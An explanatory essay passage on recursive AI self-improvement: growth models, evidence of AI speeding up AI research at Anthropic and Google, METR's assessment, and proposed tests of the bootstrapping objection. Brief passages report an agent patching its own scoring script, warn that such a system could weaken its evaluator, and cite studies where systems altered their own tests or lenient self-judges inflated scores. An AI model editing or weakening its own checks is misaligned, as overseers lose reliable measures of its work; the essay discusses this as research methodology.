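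Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. More recently, engineers at Anthropic estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, since the engineers were judging their own productivity and their work is only one of the inputs to research.

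But 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been rising. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come from the last four points, each would have added 19 percent. The calculation suggests that self-sustaining acceleration was not under way for the whole period, but it can't show whether it had begun by the end.

Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate addresses a weakness in the simple growth model, which assumes that enough poor researchers can replace any good one. That assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, a chip's research output on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do.

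Acceleration requires a return greater than 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves fast enough, progress must wait for people to do the tasks that AI can't. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can take on more tasks, but the same chips must be spread across them.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold for research staff, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work left to people. After allowing for the progress that came from more computing power, the return on capability is 3.45.

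Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges that cover the published evidence. Both returns were greater than 1 in 49 percent of the draws, and only the efficiency return fell short in another 37 percent, so efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for training and experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests could be decisive.

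### Why an acceleration might not last

The values of *a* and *b* can change as research proceeds, so progress may accelerate for a while and then fade. Suppose that training a model involves two procedures that cost the same, and AI research makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, because the other procedure costs as much as before. Further progress depends on whether AI can also improve that one. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are inexpensive to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

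*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches is very useful at first, but it soon runs out of apples. A taller robot can continue where the first one stopped. The important question for recursive self-improvement is whether the improvements an agent has already found help to build a more capable agent.

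An acceleration might also remain narrow, because AI systems could get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at work that is harder to check. The premises would then hold for the skills involved in AI research, but the effect on the rest of the economy might be small.

### Why slow progress would not prove the objection

Critics of the intelligence explosion often make good arguments that don't support the bootstrapping objection. Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate and cause a discontinuity in human history. Someone can reject all of that and still expect AI systems to keep helping to build better ones.

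The bootstrapping objection rules out much more than an explosion. Its origination claim rules out even one new idea from an AI system, and its ceiling claim rules out improvement past a fixed level, however much time, computing power and data the loop receives. A loop that improved by 1 percent a year would never look like an explosion, but if it continued, it would eventually pass any ceiling a critic had named.

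In the growth model, even a severe shortage of computing power does not produce such a ceiling. If σ is less than 1 and the number of chips never changes, research effort levels off. The loop then keeps making progress, but more and more slowly, as a human staff of fixed size would. This does not prove there is no ceiling, because the equation assumes that software can always get better.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which progress really does stop. Suppose that capability *C* depends on the quality of the algorithms *A* and the computing power for training *T* in this way:

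*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*, since more advanced algorithms need larger training runs to be useful. With a fixed amount of computing power, capability cannot exceed *T*². But this ceiling depends on the number of chips, not on what the builders put into the first system, and a company that doubles its computing power for training raises the ceiling fourfold.

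Acceleration wouldn't refute every form of the objection either. In Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Progress can accelerate without limit while people remain indispensable, as in the dependence claim.

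## What people still contribute to building AI

According to the dependence claim, AI cannot keep improving without continuing input from people. Building a better model involves choosing problems, proposing experiments, running them, judging the results and supplying computing power. AI systems now do most of the work of running experiments and a growing part of proposing them. People still choose most of the problems, decide which results to act on and pay for the chips.

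Much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the models. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### Writing code and running experiments

Claude wrote a few percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent. Anthropic counts only merged lines that it can trace to Claude, so the figure leaves out scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

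Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the extra code implied about research productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that the proportions changed or that the other work sped up too. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. One reader of Kwa's note suggested that when code is easy to produce, a team might test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

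Surveying researchers directly also has problems. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its best model as without AI. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but median estimates of the change in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

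Anthropic tests each new model in a way that does not rely on self-reports. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so Anthropic does not train its large models 52 times faster. Still, the test shows a large gain over eleven months on a task with a fixed goal and a reliable score.

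Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers with little explanation, and in about two hours it found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that a person would have needed two to three days.

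At Google, AI has improved the infrastructure that trains its successors. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that Google DeepMind built around its Gemini models. People give it a starting program and an automatic evaluator. Gemini proposes changes, the evaluator scores them, and the system bases further proposals on the best programs. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. It also made a key matrix multiplication routine 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve took days to do the kind of work that had taken engineers months.

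That is a real feedback loop, since Gemini reduced the time needed to train Gemini, but it is a weak one. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and wrote that feedback to the next version of AlphaEvolve took months. People also chose the problems and wrote the evaluators.

OpenAI described similar help when it introduced the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, saying that the team had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. OpenAI has also written that it sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Debugging a training run helps produce a successor, but the people on the team had already decided what kind of model to build.

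### Proposing experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents designed the experiments as well as running them. The problem, from AI safety, was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, and see how close it comes to its performance when trained on correct ones. The score is

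share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, recovering 23 percent of the gap would give 64.6 percent, and recovering 97 percent would give 79.4 percent.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97 percent. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, and no person designed any of their experiments. But they worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

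The division of labour matters more to the dependence claim than the score does. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and Anthropic says that setting the direction was their only meaningful role. A-Evolve-Training improved a model for several weeks without human involvement, but people had also supplied its goal and tests.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish the share of their AI research and development that AI performs. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading a project bears more directly on the dependence claim than writing code does, but the figure depends on how Anthropic decides who is leading.

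### Judging results and choosing the next step

After each experiment, someone has to decide what the result means and what to try next. Anthropic tested how well models make this decision, using records of its researchers' work with Claude. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

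Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases. In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat it in 64 percent. With 129 cases, each figure could easily be off by 4 points by chance, so the rise is suggestive but not conclusive.

Anthropic deliberately selected moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the 64 percent does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 percent of them. If all research decisions were of these two types, more than two-thirds would have to be bad ones for a model with these scores to beat the researcher more than half the time. A researcher whose work is going badly could still benefit from a second opinion, but would have to notice that it was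 going badly.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgement over whole investigations. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, which separated the choice of experiments from skill at programming. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model's work with the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so on that trend they would have matched the best human attempts less than four months earlier.

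When AI does more of the work, checking it can take up more of people's time. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The automated reviewer helps human reviewers but can't replace them, because it would have missed about two-thirds of those bugs.

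### Choosing problems

Research taste also includes knowing which problems are worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, where a model has to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model's choices matched experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 percent of attempts, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

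In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of the models scored near chance, and one scored below it. Meanwhile, models had improved quickly on most other tests, so whatever made them better at mathematics and programming did not help them on TASTE.

TasteVal and TASTE test different skills, so their results can both hold even though they seem to contradict each other. In TasteVal the question is already chosen, and the model has to find an efficient way to answer it. If its first experiment fails, it can use the result to design a better one. In TASTE the model compares two whole projects before anyone has run either, and it gets no feedback. Current training also gives models much more practice at the first kind of task, because reinforcement learning needs attempts that an evaluator can score.

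TasteVal measures how much computing power a model needs to make progress, while TASTE measures agreement with experts. If a model chose the proposal that would have turned out better, but the experts had preferred the other, TASTE would mark the model wrong. The human score of 77 percent suggests that qualified people often disagree about such proposals. A low score could therefore reflect unusual opinions as well as poor ones, though scores close to chance don't suggest consistent opinions that are ahead of their time.

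Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, which combine several of these skills. It graded the results by hand and published them in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index, so the index evidently misses something that matters in this kind of work.

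On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. A research loop that used such a model as its only judge would sometimes keep the worse result. The same bias may also have affected Anthropic's next-step test, in which one Claude model judged the suggestions of others.

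### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Tests of separate skills can't show how much faster the whole research loop has become. In 2026 Anthropic let METR investigate this from inside the company, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

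METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the company's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

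| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The main estimate is that one year now brings about as much progress as two years did before. Its interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, which is why the alternative analyses give a wider range of results.

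METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the data and finds that they also fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which would be a smaller acceleration.

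METR is confident that the company did not get these gains by increasing its training compute faster. It thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, "perhaps ≈80%". If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in the speed of progress, it alone multiplies that speed by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

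The 80 percent figure bears most directly on self-improvement and is the hardest to check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share of the acceleration.

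Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the rate of progress. If better algorithms and more training compute contributed equally in the past, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

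Cotra gives labour and experiments equal weight in algorithms research. If the computing power for experiments is fixed, research effort therefore rises with the square root of labour, and speeding up algorithmic progress two- to threefold takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster.

Anthropic employees gave a similar estimate in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. This agreement is weak support for either number, because METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence, and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If labour had four-fifths of the weight in research instead of half, an increase of 2.4 to 3.9 times would be enough, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

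METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". So in October 2026, the dependence claim still held for the company where the evidence of AI-driven acceleration is strongest.

### Supplying computing power

People also finance and build the data centres and decide which projects can use them. The chips and electricity don't themselves count as dependence on people, but decisions about how to use them do. There aren't enough chips to run every promising experiment, so whoever allocates them also chooses which problems the self-improvement loop works on. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

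More AI labour may do little to speed up AI research without more chips to run experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress through added labour already rules out the strongest versions of this claim. AI could not have sped researchers up so much if they could achieve almost nothing extra without more experiments. The argument depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the acceleration, and Davidson accepts that computing power could still become a tighter limit later.

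### Is assistance self-improvement?

Salvaggio argues that AI assistance under human direction is not self-improvement, and Pickering makes the same distinction with the term "assisted optimization". This fairly describes present practice, since people chose the problem and the scoring method in the experiments with the best results.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI could take over all the checkable parts of research while people's role in the rest changed little. The contrast between the 52-fold speed-up and the results on TASTE fits this view well.

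The reply to this objection is that people do a shrinking share of the work. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network architecture behind current language models, come years apart. It says most progress in between comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which AI does well. On this view, AI would greatly speed up research even if it never developed good taste in choosing which ideas to pursue.

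There is a limit to that speed-up, known in computing as Amdahl's law. If people do a share *h* of the work at their usual pace and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If people do 5 percent of the work and AI does the rest 10 times faster, research speeds up about 7 times. Even if AI did its part instantly, research could speed up only 20 times. Going beyond that would require AI to take over some of the remaining 5 percent or help people do it faster. Dependence on people can therefore limit how fast AI systems improve without limiting how good they eventually become.

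### A fixed requirement or a moving one

What people have to contribute to AI development has changed quickly so far. In 2023, Anthropic's staff wrote nearly all of its code. By 2026, they mostly set goals and reviewed the results, and in some studies AI agents designed every experiment. The need for people to write the code or decide which experiment to run next was already disappearing, though someone in 2023 might have thought it permanent.

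It is unclear whether AI systems will learn to choose research problems well. Anthropic suggests that they could eventually acquire research taste, as they learned to explain jokes, though it accepts that a great researcher's judgement might not come from more computing power and data. The rerun of TASTE gives no sign of improvement, but its 92 pairs of proposals, all in one field, are too few to rule it out. Lifland and colleagues are more confident. They forecast that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI researchers will probably become so good in 2027 that a company would prefer them to the best human researchers working without AI.

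Some human contributions do not depend on skill. People have to tell a model what they want, although a single message may be enough, as in Lu's example of a privately chosen 0 or 1. Companies may also keep people in charge of goals because they want to control what AI systems become. Such a rule could last long after AI had become better than people at choosing research problems, so having a person approve each project would not show that the research needed one.

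## Observations that would tell the two positions apart

The table compares the three claims in the bootstrapping objection with the strongest case for recursive self-improvement. "Allowed" means a position is compatible with an observation but gives no particular reason to expect it.

| Observation | Origination claim | Ceiling claim | Dependence claim | Strongest opposing case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
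| Benchmark scores keep rising | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Predicted |
| AI writes most of a company's code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Predicted |
| A program that edits itself improves and then stalls | Allowed | Predicted | Allowed | Allowed |
| An AI system finds a correct result that nobody had | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed | Predicted |
| Successors pass a limit that critics derived beforehand from the first system's design | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed | Predicted |
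| Each generation is better than the last at building AI systems | Ruled out | Allowed below the ceiling | Allowed while people help | Predicted |
| Gains continue for many generations without human goals, judgement or ideas | Ruled out | Allowed below the ceiling | Ruled out | Allowed |

All four positions allow the observations in the top three rows, so those observations cannot settle the dispute. The strongest case does not predict the observation in the last row, because it allows people to remain involved in the research. Of the observations that separate the positions, only new results have clearly occurred, and they refute the origination claim.

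### Why rising scores and AI-written code do not settle it

A benchmark score can rise because people bought more chips, collected better data or invented a better training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed those models, so the speed-up is consistent with the view that AI will always depend on people.

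Scores can also overstate what a system can do. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of the software projects in SWE-bench would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. It could rise from 80 to 100 percent while people still chose every experiment, and it does not show whether the new code makes the next model a better researcher. METR's November finding that AI had caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress is consistent with both the ceiling and the dependence claims, because progress can speed up below a ceiling or under human direction.

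### Two generations from the same start

In a more direct test, an earlier and a later AI system each build a successor from the same starting materials, such as an untrained network, a body of data and some training software, with the same computing power and time. Testers then compare the two successors on tasks that neither builder has seen. If the later system's successor is better, the ability to build AI systems has improved by one step. If the successors are equally good, whatever raised the later system's other scores did not help it build a successor.

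The common start matters because a system that improves only itself changes both the builder and the system it builds on. A large gain could come from a better builder or from a starting system with more easily fixed faults. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove that if a system's state completely determines its improver, no number of ordinary self-improvement runs can separate these explanations. They call the same-start comparison a "swap test".

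Few researchers have compared an earlier and a later version of an improvement procedure from identical starting points with equal budgets. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four made this comparison. The later version did better in three of the four, and the other, STOP, had mixed results. In one of the three, which tested a system called MetaRSI, the original improver raised a program's score by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the score of an identical copy by 7.2. This is good evidence of a single step of recursive self-improvement, on the tasks in that study.

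A more common experiment lets the improver change in one run and freezes it in another. In *SelfSearch* (2026), freezing it lowered average success on SWE-bench by 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model, so letting it change seems to have helped over the whole run. But the two versions were soon working on different agents, so the experiment does not show that a later improver beats an earlier one when both start with the same agent.

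### A worked example

In this invented example, each AI system builds a successor from the same starting materials. The first system scores 50 on a test of skill at building AI systems, and the next three score 60, 66 and 69.6. The gains are 10, 6 and 3.6 points, each 60 percent of the one before. If that pattern continues, the gains will never total more than 25 points, so no successor will pass 75.

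If the successors instead score 60, 71 and 83.1, the gains grow from 10 to 11 to 12.1, and the pattern doesn't suggest a limit. In terms of *f*, better systems are raising the limit on their successors.

Three generations are too few to establish a ceiling, though they can suggest one. The table adds two more patterns: constant gains, and gains of 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on, which shrink but whose total grows without limit.

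| Gains | Total after 3 generations | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 3.6, … | 19.6 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 25 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, … | 18.3 | 22.8 | 29.3 | None |
| 10, 10, 10, … | 30 | 50 | 100 | None |
| 10, 11, 12.1, … | 33.1 | 61.1 | 159.4 | None |

After five generations, the series with a ceiling is still slightly ahead of the one whose gains shrink but whose total has no ceiling. The two separate clearly only later.

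### Noise and the number of rounds

Real scores also vary by chance. Suppose that when one system builds several successors, their scores typically differ from the average by 3 points. The second gain minus the first would typically be off by 6.7 points, because the middle system's score enters the calculation twice. The true difference is −4 in the series with a ceiling and +1 in the growing series, so one build per generation would not be enough to distinguish the two series. Averaging 45 builds per generation would cut the error to 1 point. Distinguishing gains of 10 and 11 from gains of 10 and 10 would take about 180 builds per generation.

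More generations help too, since the patterns move further apart, but each generation of a leading model takes months and a great deal of money. Cost was a problem even with the cheap agents in the ignition test in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. A self-improved agent and a human-designed one did about equally well. The self-improved agent's average came close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the human-designed agent's took about 40. This may mean the self-improved agent was more efficient, but the researchers said a decisive comparison would cost too much.

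A long list of accepted improvements does not remove the need for repeated runs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a loop that tries 99 changes, none of which makes a real difference, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. Random errors alone would lead it to accept 4.2 changes on average. The best score would rise by about 2.5 times the typical error, more and more slowly as new records became rarer.

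The loop that produced the agents in the ignition test also tried 99 changes. It accepted seven in its main run and two and four in two others, an average of 4.3. The calculation is only a reference point, because real proposals differ in quality and many are worse than the current version. But the number of accepted changes is weak evidence by itself, and a curve fitted to the best score so far can flatten even when there is no ceiling. The final agent also beat the starting agent on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the changes, which is better evidence that the system improved.

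### Taking people out for several rounds

To test the dependence claim, researchers could split one research loop into two branches. People would keep choosing problems, judging results and suggesting ideas in one branch, while AI systems would do all of this in the other. Both branches would get the same computing power and access to data, and independent examiners would test each generation without passing the results back to either branch.

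If only the branch without people stalls, those systems needed human input. If both stall, something else is the cause, perhaps a shortage of chips or good ideas. If the two branches improve at the same rate for many generations, that is strong evidence against the dependence claim.

The test needs several generations because human judgement can keep guiding a loop long after its designers leave, through a scoring rule, a list of promising ideas or a well-chosen set of problems. A branch that relies on this earlier judgement might keep up for two or three rounds and then fall behind once it has solved the problems people left it.

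No published experiment comes close to this. Chen, Wang and Qu found that in almost all the work they surveyed, people still audited the outcomes even when a program did the scoring. The research agents in the ignition test came from an eight-day run without intervention, but people had fixed the goal and the tests beforehand, as they had for A-Evolve-Training.

During the eight-day run, an AI system did one piece of maintenance that people normally do. The scoring script for one task failed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a small patch that prevented this. The system repaired the script instead of exploiting the fault, but a system that can repair its evaluator can also weaken it.

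The examiners therefore have to be independent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe one study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their hidden accuracy did not change. In 14 of the 90 studies they reviewed, the system could change its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside standard for checking the changes.

### Training a model only on old texts

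Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The date of the texts, the wording of the questions and the number of attempts stay fixed. The number of attempts matters for the same reason as in the pass@*k* dispute. With enough attempts, someone who already knows the answer could eventually find it among a very large number of nonsensical ones.

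A model that passed would have moved from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity, which Klainerman doubts any optimisation can do. This would refute the version of the ceiling claim in which machines can only recombine ideas within a framework people gave them. It would give little evidence about whether machines depend on people, since people would have chosen the problem and recognised the answer.

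A failure would be much harder to interpret, because old texts are scarce. Researchers led from the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens of historical text. The earliest version's training text stops at 1913. Current models learn from trillions of tokens, so a historical model may fail at relativity because it is bad at physics in general. A model of the same size trained on an equal amount of modern text would be a useful control. If it could not handle ordinary physics problems either, the historical model's failure would not be evidence of a ceiling.

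A more modest experiment of this kind has already worked. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a simple language model on abstracts of materials science papers. The model represented each word by a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They ranked materials by how closely the materials' names were related to "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. When they used only abstracts from before a given year, the top 50 candidates were on average eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to become the subject of thermoelectric research within five years. The old papers contained clues that their readers had not yet followed up. This counts against the idea that a machine can return only what people already know, but finding such clues is much easier than inventing a new theory of gravity.

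Later knowledge can easily leak into these experiments and spoil them. A scanned book from 1905 may include an introduction from 1960, and a library may have the wrong date for a document. The questions can also give away the answer. Asking a model whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time reveals most of Einstein's idea.

For proofs, the mathematical results of late 2026 are already a better test than old texts, because nobody had the answers beforehand, so they could not have leaked. Old texts are most useful for studying large conceptual changes, which are too rare for researchers to wait for the next one.

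### Work that no program can score

Most evidence of rapid improvement comes from tasks that a computer can check. To find out whether the gains extend to other tasks, researchers could give successive generations of models the same open-ended work, such as choosing a research problem or deciding which of several surprising results to trust. Each model would have the same time and computing power, and experts would judge the work without knowing who or what produced it.

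If later models improved about as much on this work as on programming and mathematics, the dependence claim would lose its best support. If they improved only on programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked, people would still be supplying something that present methods do not teach. On TASTE, newer models did no better than older ones at choosing between research proposals, which currently favours the second possibility. But detecting a rise from 60 to 65 percent agreement with experts would require about 750 separate pairs of proposals for each model, and TASTE has 92.

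Replacing the experts with another AI model would be cheaper but could hide the problem. Suppose training teaches a model a confident writing style that earns it 8 undeserved points from its usual judge. If a second judge shares half of that bias, its scores will show 4 points of improvement that never happened. A judge from a different company may still have the same biases. In the study of the overly generous judge, models from other families accepted the same mistakes.

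Researchers have rarely relied on human experts alone to evaluate open-ended work. Of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng reviewed, 25 involved at least some open-ended work. Only one of those used human raters alone, while 15 combined several kinds of evaluator, four used only AI judges, and five tested only on the tasks used in development.

### Other explanations for a gain

A later system may do better simply because it used more computing power. Equal budgets for the final test are not enough if one system had thousands of extra attempts beforehand. A fair comparison gives the original system the same total resources and lets it search for as long as the self-improving one did. Only 33 of the 90 studies matched budgets. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, calls a gain self-improvement only if it is measured against a control lineage.

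A system can also improve by learning from a stronger model. In the eight-day run, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed changes to agents that used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from knowledge that Opus wrote into the agents' code. The researchers had found that more expensive models did no better than Flash on these tasks within the budget, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. Such gains may stop once the system matches the stronger model, so a test of the ceiling claim should exclude any model stronger than the one under study.

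Leaked answers have a similar effect. A model may have seen the test questions in its training data, or its developers may have used the test to decide which version to keep. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 14 studies used their evaluation tasks for selection in some way, and eight did not state how the evaluation related to the loop. They used an AI assistant for the first reading of the papers, and human checks of a random sample suggest that the overall figures overstate how careful the studies were. They counted 60 percent of studies as using tasks that played no part in selection, but in the sample it was 45 percent.

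Finally, researchers choose which runs to publish. Suppose ten teams each run a loop that achieves nothing, and chance moves their results by about 3 points. On average, the luckiest team will still see a gain of about 4.6 points, and that team is the most likely to write a paper. About three-quarters of the 90 studies reported only one run of the loop or left out the number of runs. Researchers could largely remove this problem by announcing the test in advance and reporting every run.

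### Measuring the feedback directly

Some researchers have tried to measure the whole research loop. Mikhail Burtsev's model from September 2026, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines recursive gain *a* and frontier hardness σ with what it calls operational closure, χ. This is the share of the potential gain that survives evaluation, integration and training and reaches the next system. Together they give

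*R* = χ*a*/σ

An extra improvement leads to larger improvements in later cycles if *R* is greater than 1, and its effect fades if *R* is less than 1. Suppose a better model could make later research 30 percent more productive, but only half of that benefit reaches the next system (χ = 0.5), while the remaining problems have become 20 percent harder. *R* is then 15/20, or 0.75. If the company wasted less of the benefit and χ rose to 0.8, *R* would be 24/20, or 1.2.

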